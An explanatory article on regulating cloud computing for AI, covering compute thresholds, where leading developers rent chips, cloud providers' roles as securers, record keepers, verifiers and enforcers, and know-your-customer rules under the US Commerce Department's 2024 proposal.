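# Regulating cloud computing for AI: customer checks, compute controls and security assessment

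## Cloud computing, AI and the two aims of cloud regulation

Cloud computing means renting out computing power, storage or software over a network. The few largest cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Banks, hospitals and ministries keep their records with cloud providers, and to protect such customers, governments have long had rules on how providers must secure the data they hold. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are customers too. Most of them own too few machines for their work and have to rent more from a provider, so rules for providers can also affect AI developers. Since about 2023, governments have taken an interest in the cloud for this reason as well.

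### Training, inference and the units of compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During *training*, the developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. This often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working as one machine. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. For example, when someone asks a chatbot a question, chips in a data centre run the model to produce the reply.

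Both use compute, or computing power. Its smallest unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Cloud providers commonly bill by the *chip-hour*, which is one chip available to a customer for one hour. The number of FLOP is the number of chip-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed per second, and the share of that speed that the software achieves. For example, a developer that rents 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, for ninety days gets 21.6 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so if the software achieves 40% of that speed, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

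Governments have set legal thresholds of this size. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reported that three or four existing models had crossed the EU threshold. The invented run falls between the two thresholds. Its chips could do at most about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days at peak speed, and they would cross the EU threshold at anything above roughly 13% of that speed. For a run closer to a threshold, the share of peak speed achieved could determine whether the run crosses it. The developer can measure that share, but a bill for chip-hours doesn't include it.

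Final training runs also use only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that share went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A law that counts only the FLOP of final runs therefore misses most of a large developer's computing.

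### Where the leading developers get their compute

Developers use several makes of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares their computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The figures for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 were as follows.

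| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% range | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company's own fleet, plus some renting |
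| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company's own fleet |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, public since October 2026, describes in unusual detail what renting from hyperscalers involves. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three also compete with Anthropic, hold investments in it and buy its models. The prospectus warns that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and that they might learn about Anthropic's business from its use of their machines. Anthropic uses its own software to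 assign jobs to chips across the suppliers. No single supplier can therefore see all of Anthropic's computing, which is a problem for any rule that relies on what one provider can see.

The specialised end of the market is open to very young firms. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Between May and October Anthropic also agreed with SpaceX, which owns its direct competitor SpaceXAI, on up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Google rents from SpaceX as well. Even hyperscalers rent from other clouds. According to Epoch AI, Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from specialised clouds and then rents it to its own customers. The specialised clouds that own those machines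 may therefore know nothing about the developers using them.

A developer can also lease a data centre whole. OpenAI took a twenty-year lease in August 2026 on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, will own and operate. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure for the site, with the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity due in 2028. OpenAI's entire fleet had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic has a comparable programme, Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips directly and other firms run the buildings on its behalf; the first such site began work in 2026. The trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, sets the two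 sides of this approach next to each other. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. (Other totals are in circulation, because the categories in the prospectus overlap.)

Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Meta own very large fleets of chips, and their own AI laboratories use part of them. Google rents a large part of its chips to other firms or uses them for other internal purposes.

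### What provider and customer each control

Cloud customers can rent three kinds of service. With *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the customer rents largely bare machines and runs its own software on them. A managed platform, or *platform as a service* (PaaS), includes software that the provider maintains. The customer supplies data and a training program, and the provider's system assigns the chips and restarts jobs that fail. A customer that wants only a finished model can send it requests over an API, a channel through which one program calls another, without direct access to the machine on which the model runs. This is a form of *software as a service* (SaaS).

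Each party is responsible for securing the layers that only it can change, a principle the industry calls shared responsibility.

| Layer | Raw infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, power, chips, network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Separation of one customer from another | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and AI software | Customer | Mostly provider | Provider |
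| Model weights | Customer | Customer, inside the provider's tools | The model's developer or the cloud that hosts it |
| Passwords, keys and staff access on the customer's side | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A developer that rents a cluster is responsible for protecting its access keys, so the provider has met its obligations even if a thief copies the model weights using a key the developer left in a public file. The provider is responsible for keeping customers' virtual machines separate, and it has failed to do so if another tenant breaks through that separation and reads the weights from memory. Contracts set the exact division of responsibility, which varies by product. For example, a developer that rents entire physical servers takes over some of the work that a provider of virtual machines would do.

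OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over the chips that serve customers who buy through these cloud companies, and so could not move them to research. It is therefore unclear whose compute this is, and the two developers have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the chips, while OpenAI, until 2026, recorded a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips.

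Proposals to regulate AI developers through the cloud mostly concern raw infrastructure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute provider as a firm that gives customers access to hardware and enough freedom to decide what to run on it. This definition includes some managed platforms but excludes access to a finished model, so a rule based on it would apply to the company that trains a model but not to a person who misuses it through an API.

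### Why compute looks governable

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is the easiest of them to govern, and give four properties as the reason:

- It is *detectable*. Large-scale training and inference often take thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and a great deal of electricity.
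- It is *excludable*. A chip is a physical object, and its owner can keep people away from it, whereas data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy.
- It is *quantifiable*. One can count chips and measure their speed.
- It comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. A handful of firms, sometimes a single one, dominate chip design, the making of chips and the supply of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

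The argument is about chips in general, and some parts apply better than others to rented chips. Exclusion is, if anything, easier in the cloud, because a provider can close an account the same day, while a government that regrets a chip sale has to get the chip back. Providers can easily count their chips, but outsiders struggle to. In the table of developers, for example, Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Detection has a similar weakness, since a building that draws a gigawatt is easy to spot but its tenants are hard to identify. Concentration is greatest among chipmakers, and new companies such as Volta can still enter the cloud market.

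The argument also weakens over time. Heim and colleagues concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. They answer that as long as more compute yields more capability, the strongest models of the day will come from a few large and visible developers. That is a fair defence of rules for frontier models, but a much weaker one of rules against dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level takes less compute every year. Some specialised models needed relatively little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took under 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

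### Regulation of the cloud and regulation through the cloud

Regulation *of* the cloud concerns whether the product is secure, whether it will keep running, and which governments can give its owner orders. Regulators examine the provider, and the rules exist largely to protect its customers and the people who depend on them. Regulation *through* the cloud concerns who the customers are and what they do with the provider's machines. The provider works for the state as a regulatory intermediary, much as a bank does under money-laundering law.

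Neither kind of cloud regulation began with AI. Heim and colleagues mention in *Governing Through the Cloud* that EU data protection law already governs how providers handle personal data, and that laws against child sexual abuse material require providers to report it when they find it on their systems. The two aims can also conflict, because a provider that cannot read its customers' code and data is safer to rent from but has less information to give a regulator.

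Suppose the developer with 10,000 rented H100s is a start-up that rents raw infrastructure from a specialised cloud in another country. Before the start-up signs anything, an auditor may have assessed how the provider screens staff, patches servers and keeps tenants apart, which is regulation of the cloud. Regulation through the cloud begins when the start-up applies for an account. A know-your-customer rule would require the provider to establish who owns and directs the company. Because the chips are in one country and their user is in another, export law might also require a licence for the rental, as it would for a shipment of the same chips. Over the ninety days, the provider's meter records 21.6 million chip-hours, and a reporting rule could require the provider to notify the authorities that a customer has probably trained a model above a threshold.

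The same ninety days again raise questions about the provider's own conduct. By the end, the model weights on its disks are worth stealing. A rule on protecting hosted models would make the provider responsible for securing the building and the partitions between tenants, and the start-up responsible for its keys and staff. If the data centre fails on day sixty, a supervisor of critical infrastructure may want to know why, especially if the failure also cut off access to a hospital's records. If the provider's home government demands the start-up's files, the law on jurisdiction determines whether the provider must hand them over.

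Nearly all of this assumes that the start-up is a cloud provider's customer. If it had leased the building and brought in its own chips, the landlord might see little more than the electricity bill. If it had owned everything, no outside provider could check its identity or count its computing hours, and the government would have to impose those duties on the developer itself. Heim and Fist's group would treat a company that supplies its own compute as a compute provider, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

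## Cloud providers as intermediaries for AI rules

A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that the law uses to check its customers, keep records on them or enforce rules against them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, proposed studying regulation as a relationship between three parties instead of the usual two, with the intermediary at the centre, between the regulator and the target. Governments, for example, require airlines to check passengers' identities, keep records of who flew and refuse to board certain people. The start-up that rents 10,000 H100s would be the target of AI rules, and its cloud provider would be the intermediary.

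### Banks and clouds

The closest model is banking. No government can watch every transfer of criminal money, so money-laundering law requires banks to do part of the work. Banks must identify their customers, keep records of transactions, question suspicious ones, and refuse or report some of them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards, and a country that falls short of them can lose easy access to the American banking system. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government give cloud providers a similar duty to know their customers.

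There are far fewer cloud providers than banks to supervise. The newsletter Interconnected counted more than 4,000 American banks in 2023, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, but only a handful of cloud providers that mattered for AI. The largest cloud providers also have banks as customers, so they already know how to satisfy strict auditors.

The comparison with banks is weaker in other ways. Banks look for signs of crime, but training a large model is legal. A cloud provider would mostly look for missing paperwork, such as a report that a developer never filed for a training run above the reporting threshold. Banks seldom compete with their depositors, and they can usually close one suspicious account without much loss. A cloud company as young as Volta probably can't afford to lose a customer as large as Anthropic.

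### The four roles

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers. The table lists the main duties in each role and the paper's 2024 assessment of what providers could already do.

| Role | Main duties | Feasibility in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Guard the building, keep the machines' built-in software up to date, separate tenants, run firewalls | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
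| Record keeper | Store who the customer is, which machines it had and for how long | High, since providers already collect most of this for billing |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, whether a large job is training or inference, and how much compute it took | Likely for large jobs; checking the training data would require access to the customer's code or data |
| Enforcer | Refuse, slow, cap or end service | High for a whole account; cutting off a single model would require access to the customer's code or data |

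A verifier goes further than a record keeper by comparing the stored information with what the customer has declared. Suppose the start-up tells its provider that it is training several small models, but the usage data look like one large run. The provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual payment, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer was unconvincing. Heim and colleagues would accept spot checks for less risky work and reserve continuous monitoring for the riskiest. Before giving a developer access to a large cluster, a provider could also require proof that the developer has notified the government of the planned run.

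In many cases the cloud provider would keep its records and release them to the government only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. It would report automatically only for special events, such as a very large training run. The records would give regulators a second source of information about developers, who otherwise report on themselves and have growing reasons to obscure the results. They would also help investigators trace a harmful system back to the people who built it.

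A provider could enforce rules without ending service, for example by slowing a job or limiting its size until approval arrives. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because the grounds for cutting off a customer may come from the police or an intelligence agency, and a violation that the provider discovers may deserve only a fine.

### What the law requires today

Securing is the only one of the four roles that the law widely imposes, and it does so through general rules that protect model weights only incidentally. US law, for example, requires data centres that hold health records or arms-related data to take precautions, and EU data protection law covers personal data of every kind.

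The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Commerce Department proposed rules for checking foreign customers' identities. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still urging the government to make cloud providers screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). The EU AI Act instead places its duties for large models on the developer.

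US export law now requires cloud providers to act partly as verifiers and enforcers for one group of customers. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. A provider therefore has to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and how much compute the customer gets, and without a licence it has to keep that customer below the limit. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau,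 says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule applies whether or not the customer's model is dangerous, and neither US nor EU law yet requires a provider to halt a training run because the model is dangerous.

### The argument and its premises

The case for going further rests on four premises:

1. Developers of frontier AI need very large amounts of compute.
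2. They rent much of it from a few firms.
3. Those firms can learn what a regulator needs to know at low cost.
4. Governments can compel those firms to act, and the firms will comply.

**Frontier AI needs a very large amount of compute.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for using compute to decide which models to regulate. Regulators would ideally go by a model's abilities, but developers often discover these only after training or even after release, whereas compute gives an indication of them beforehand. Only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry would be small. Spending has kept rising since that paper, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

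Cheaper training weakens this premise, as the discussion of thresholds showed, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken it further. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Running a downloaded model takes far less compute than training it did, so the user may not need a cloud. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, cites an argument by Alexander that such models make control through compute partly obsolete. Smith answers that customer checks would add a layer of protection for open-weight models, because many of their users run them on rented machines. Such checks work for a company with thousands of chips, but not for someone with a few machines in an office. If the four-month gap persists, controls on the leading closed models will delay wider access to similar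 abilities by about that long.

**Only some leading developers rent most of their compute.** Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the five leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, and they accounted for about 48% of the compute the five used at the end of 2025. They may become owners too. Epoch AI notes reports that both want to invest in their own compute and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

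Heim and colleagues define a provider broadly enough that companies with their own data centres would have the same duties. But these companies have no outside firm to check their claims, and having an independent firm do so was much of the reason for using an intermediary.

A cloud provider can probably learn what it needs to know about a large training run at little extra cost if the whole run takes place on its servers, because most of the necessary data come from billing and maintenance. A developer that wants to avoid attention could divide the run among several providers. At 40% of peak speed, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days takes about 32,000 H100s. If the developer spent thirty days with each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, each provider would count only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But each would see that the customer had enough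 chips to cross the threshold within ninety days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total.

They add that a next-generation model may need ten times the compute of its predecessor. If the threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips. This obstacle only applies to models far above the threshold. A developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two providers and stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ at each. Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic does so for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone therefore has to add up each customer's compute across providers. If the providers do this by exchanging customer data, they may face problems under competition law, which reporting to a single regulator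 would avoid.

Detecting misuse is harder and more expensive. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring the content of customers' work at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques that protect privacy. Providers could instead look for unusual amounts of inference, for example by someone using AI to search for software flaws, but ordinary customers may use just as much. The premise is therefore fairly sound for large training runs but weak for most harmful uses of a finished model.

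Regulating AI through cloud providers requires that governments can compel providers to act and that providers comply. In the United States, the power to compel is incomplete. Heim and colleagues explain that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could support controls on foreign customers, but only while the president maintains a state of national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, but it doesn't establish continuing checks. Overseeing American developers through their cloud providers would probably require a new law. If only one country passed such a law, developers could move their work elsewhere. The United States and its allies could respond by selling advanced chips only to countries with similar rules. This would come at some cost to their own chipmakers and would work only while they lead in chips.

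Whether providers would comply depends partly on their financial interests, which are complicated when an AI developer's main cloud suppliers also invest in it and compete with it, as Anthropic's do. These suppliers also receive a share of the revenue when they sell access to Anthropic's models. A provider that suspended Anthropic would lose that revenue and Anthropic's payments for computing, and its investment would probably fall in value. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships of this kind in January 2024.

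The conflict of interest can also work against the customer. A provider with a rival model might be too quick to find fault with a customer, or might learn useful things about the customer's training runs while checking them. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that intermediaries pursue their own goals and that it matters who selects them. A developer selects its own cloud provider, so it can look for a lenient one.

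Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences that a dishonest provider could lose, and limits on the closest partnerships. These measures should work best for record keeping, because auditors can compare a provider's usage records with invoices, power bills and the customer's own accounts. Judgement is harder to audit because a provider can always find a reason why a large customer's odd behaviour wasn't suspicious enough to report. Fixed triggers for reports and cut-offs would leave less to the provider's discretion, and so would reduce the effect of the conflict of interest.

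The largest providers may welcome these duties. Interconnected warned in 2023 that such regulation would strengthen the incumbents, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting it. Microsoft's policy paper that year proposed obligations to know "one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content" (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, 2026). A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers than a new firm like Volta can. That is a reason to keep the duties simple and apply them only to providers with enough chips for frontier work, though a small provider with one enormous customer would still have to comply.

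### When the provider is also the developer

Google is the clearest case of a provider that would have to check itself. It holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Two of the four roles still work fairly well when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company. Google has strong reasons to protect its own model weights from theft, and its engineers need usage records to run the machines even when no customer is billed. But those records lack the outside check that comes with renting to another company, when both companies' accounts must show the same payment. To verify compliance, Google employees would have to check their colleagues' declarations, and to enforce the rules, Google would have to halt its own product. Heim and colleagues recognise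 that the incentives for false reporting are unusually strong in such cases.

They propose that regulators inspect these companies directly if necessary, and they compare the problem with that of corporations that own banks. They also suggest a registry of advanced chips, which would give inspectors an independent figure for how much compute a company should have. For Google, the registry would need to include deliveries from the factories, since Google doesn't buy most of its chips from another chip designer. With inspections and a registry, the government would do most of the checking itself, so the intermediary model adds little to ordinary regulation for developers of this kind.

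Google would still be an intermediary for Anthropic, and the difficulty is that the two companies are rivals. One remedy is to let the provider collect only a few fixed measurements and send them to the regulator, without sharing them with its own AI laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports Smith's more drastic suggestion that by 2029 or 2030 the most advanced compute should perhaps be in a national laboratory and not at a company such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Anthropic. That would remove the commercial conflict, but the government would then be running the machines it had to oversee.

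### Cutting off a customer

Suppose the government wants the provider to stop the start-up's ninety-day run on day sixty. This is technically easy because training programs regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so the start-up would lose only the work done since the last one. Each day of delay would leave 240,000 chip-hours unused. If the order turned out to be wrong, the start-up would mostly have lost money and time, for which the government could compensate it at least in part.

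The checkpoint also makes the order easy to evade, because the start-up can copy the files to another cloud and continue there unless the provider blocks access to them. Epoch AI estimates that frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so the start-up could look for chips in many other places. An effective order would have to freeze the checkpoint or reach every provider with a large enough cluster.

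Stopping a model that already serves millions of people is much more disruptive, because it immediately hurts users who have done nothing wrong. A provider that only rents out machines usually can't single out one model, so it might have to shut down the developer's entire account, including older models that nobody considers dangerous. A provider that runs the finished model itself and sells access to it can be more selective. In either case, an order to one cloud provider may achieve little, since a developer like Anthropic can shift work to its other suppliers.

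In the nearest precedent, US officials used export controls in June 2026 to order a developer, Anthropic, to limit foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The episode drew a wave of criticism. A cloud provider would find it harder to limit such an order to the intended users, because it generally knows less than the developer about who is using the model.

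Heim and colleagues suggest that a central AI authority within the Commerce Department could give orders to cloud providers, though it would need new legal powers to stop an American developer's run. They name three possible grounds for such an order: the customer has used more compute than its approval allows, has deployed a model that is actively causing harm, or is on the Entity List, the department's list of organisations under export restrictions. They also call for a process of appeal and corrective action, but their proposal is conceptual and does not set the standard of proof or the deadlines.

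The developers disagree about giving any agency such a power. Pielemeier and colleagues compared their positions in November 2026. Anthropic favours an agency that can block the release of a model with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI hasn't addressed whether the government's testing body should be able to halt a release, and Meta rejects review before release. Microsoft asked Congress in December for a power to halt dangerous releases. A power limited to releases wouldn't stop a training run, and it might not let a government withdraw a model already in use.

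The evidence required should depend on the grounds for acting. If a customer appears to have exceeded its approved compute, the provider's usage records might be enough to justify a short pause, during which the customer could show that the chips were doing something else. Those records can't show that a deployed model is causing harm, so the authority would need evidence of harm from victims, independent testers or the developer's own logs.

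How much damage a mistaken order would do should determine when it can be appealed. A pause in training could start at once and expire after a few days unless a court or an independent panel extended it. A shutdown of a widely used service should normally come after a hearing, unless serious harm is already under way, and give hospitals and other dependent customers time to switch. The developer should receive the order first because it can usually act more precisely than its cloud provider. The provider would enforce the order only if the developer refused or had lost control of the model.

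A provider can also suspend a customer under its terms of service, without a government order. The customer's remedy then depends on its contract, and the provider may also be the customer's investor, competitor or both.

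## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a firm to find out who its customer is and who stands behind that customer, both before and while providing a service. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud providers, unlike banks, had no such duty in 2023, even for customers renting advanced AI chips. Later proposals differ on which customers to check and how much to tell the government.

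### The parts of a customer check

The simplest part is *identification*. When the start-up applies for its 10,000 H100s, the provider asks for its legal name, address and proof of incorporation, and checks them against a company register or other evidence.

Those papers may not show who is in charge, so the provider also looks for the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The usual American definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the start-up. The investor controls the holding company and therefore its entire 40% stake, which is above the threshold, even though multiplying the two percentages gives only 24%. A provider that checks only the start-up's share register will find the holding company but not the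 investor.

*Continuing checks* look for changes after the account opens, such as a new owner, a much larger order or logins from an unexpected country. *Reporting* means passing information to the authorities. Banks must report any transaction they judge suspicious, and every cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, whether or not it seems suspicious.

Egan and Heim draw two warnings from the history of American banking. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks followed them until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 that year. Reports then rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Some split large sums into deposits below $10,000, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

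### Controlling access instead of chip sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and a bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim preferred to monitor the rentals and require a licence only for large ones to organisations on the Entity List.

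Part of Egan and Heim's case is that ending a rental is much easier than recovering an exported chip. A buyer of chips can also combine many small shipments into a large cluster without the US government's knowledge. With rentals, the government could ignore small uses, restrict the largest ones and change the limits quickly. They feared that a complete ban would send Chinese customers to suppliers elsewhere. American providers would lose the business, and the US government would no longer know what those customers were doing.

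This advantage lasts only until the training run ends, because a provider can switch off the chips but can't recall model weights that the customer has already downloaded. Controlling access is therefore only better than controlling sales if the checks take place before or during the run.

Egan and Heim would apply the full checks to customers whose total compute reached the level used to train the leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which took somewhat more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing the checks. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the start-up would set off the warnings on days 15 and 24 and reach the threshold on day 29. (A provider that assumed the chips were running at peak speed would expect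 it on day 12.)

The provider would rarely have to wait for these warnings, because customers usually negotiate orders of this size with sales staff. It could therefore finish its checks before the customer used any compute. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more compute than almost anyone else. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it as training became more efficient or raising it as society became better at managing the risks.

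Above the threshold, the provider would collect details of directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, ask what the compute was for, and look into any subletting. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Signs of high risk could include a board with close ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for much more compute than the best current models need. The last sign would also apply to an honest developer attempting a big advance, which suits the scheme's aim, because Egan and Heim wanted the government to have early warning of sudden jumps in capability as well as of bad actors.

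### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed checks on a far larger group of customers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require every American provider of infrastructure as a service, whatever its size, to check every foreign customer, including those on free trials. A main concern was foreign hackers who rent American servers, but the proposal also included a duty to report large AI training runs. The department took comments until 29 April, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

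Each provider would have to write and follow a *customer identification programme*. For a new account, it would work as follows:

1. The provider determines whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. This category includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. If they all are, the rule requires nothing more.
2. If any of them is foreign, the provider collects names, addresses, the places from which the customer will use the service, payment details, email addresses and telephone numbers. It also records the internet addresses used to access or administer the account, with dates and times.
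3. Before opening the account, the provider verifies these identities through documents or other evidence, until it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is.
4. If verification fails, the provider follows written procedures for refusing the customer, restricting or watching the account, or closing it.
5. The provider repeats its checks periodically and requires the customer to report new beneficial owners. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used.

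The provider would certify its programme to the department every year and state how many foreign customers it couldn't verify. The department could demand a copy of the programme within ten days and request an audit. A provider could obtain an exemption by running an approved anti-abuse programme that monitors customers' behaviour for warning signs. The exemption wouldn't cover the reports on AI training.

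**Foreign resellers** buy cloud services from an American provider and sell them on. They would need their own customer identification programmes, which the American provider would have to collect and certify. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

**Special measures** would let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person who had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The secretary could do the same for a whole country where many people used the services this way. A measure would last up to a year and could be renewed, but providers wouldn't have to act on it for the first 180 days. That delay might be tolerable for a country with a long-standing problem, but an individual hacker would be gone by then. The grounds cover only malicious cyber activity,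 so the secretary couldn't use a special measure simply because a foreign developer was training a dangerous model.

Providers would have to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The rule borrows its definition of knowledge from export law, which includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't escape the duty by choosing not to ask. The department left the technical threshold to later interpretive rules, which would have made it easier to update, but the proposal alone didn't make clear which customers a provider would have to report.

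The department gave examples of transactions that must be reported. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In another, a training run does not meet the technical conditions at first but becomes reportable when the plans change. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building owned by someone else. The company must report the run, but the building's owner does not have to.

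A report would give the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the developer protects its model weights and list any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years. The provider would have to ask the customer for much of this. The department could ask follow-up questions, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for approval under the reporting duty itself.

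The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If the start-up paid $2 per chip-hour, its ninety-day rental would cost $43.2 million, and a provider that failed to report it could owe up to $86.4 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Any specialised cloud would take penalties of this size seriously if regulators were more willing to impose them than bank regulators were in the 1970s.

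### The executive orders and the rule's current status

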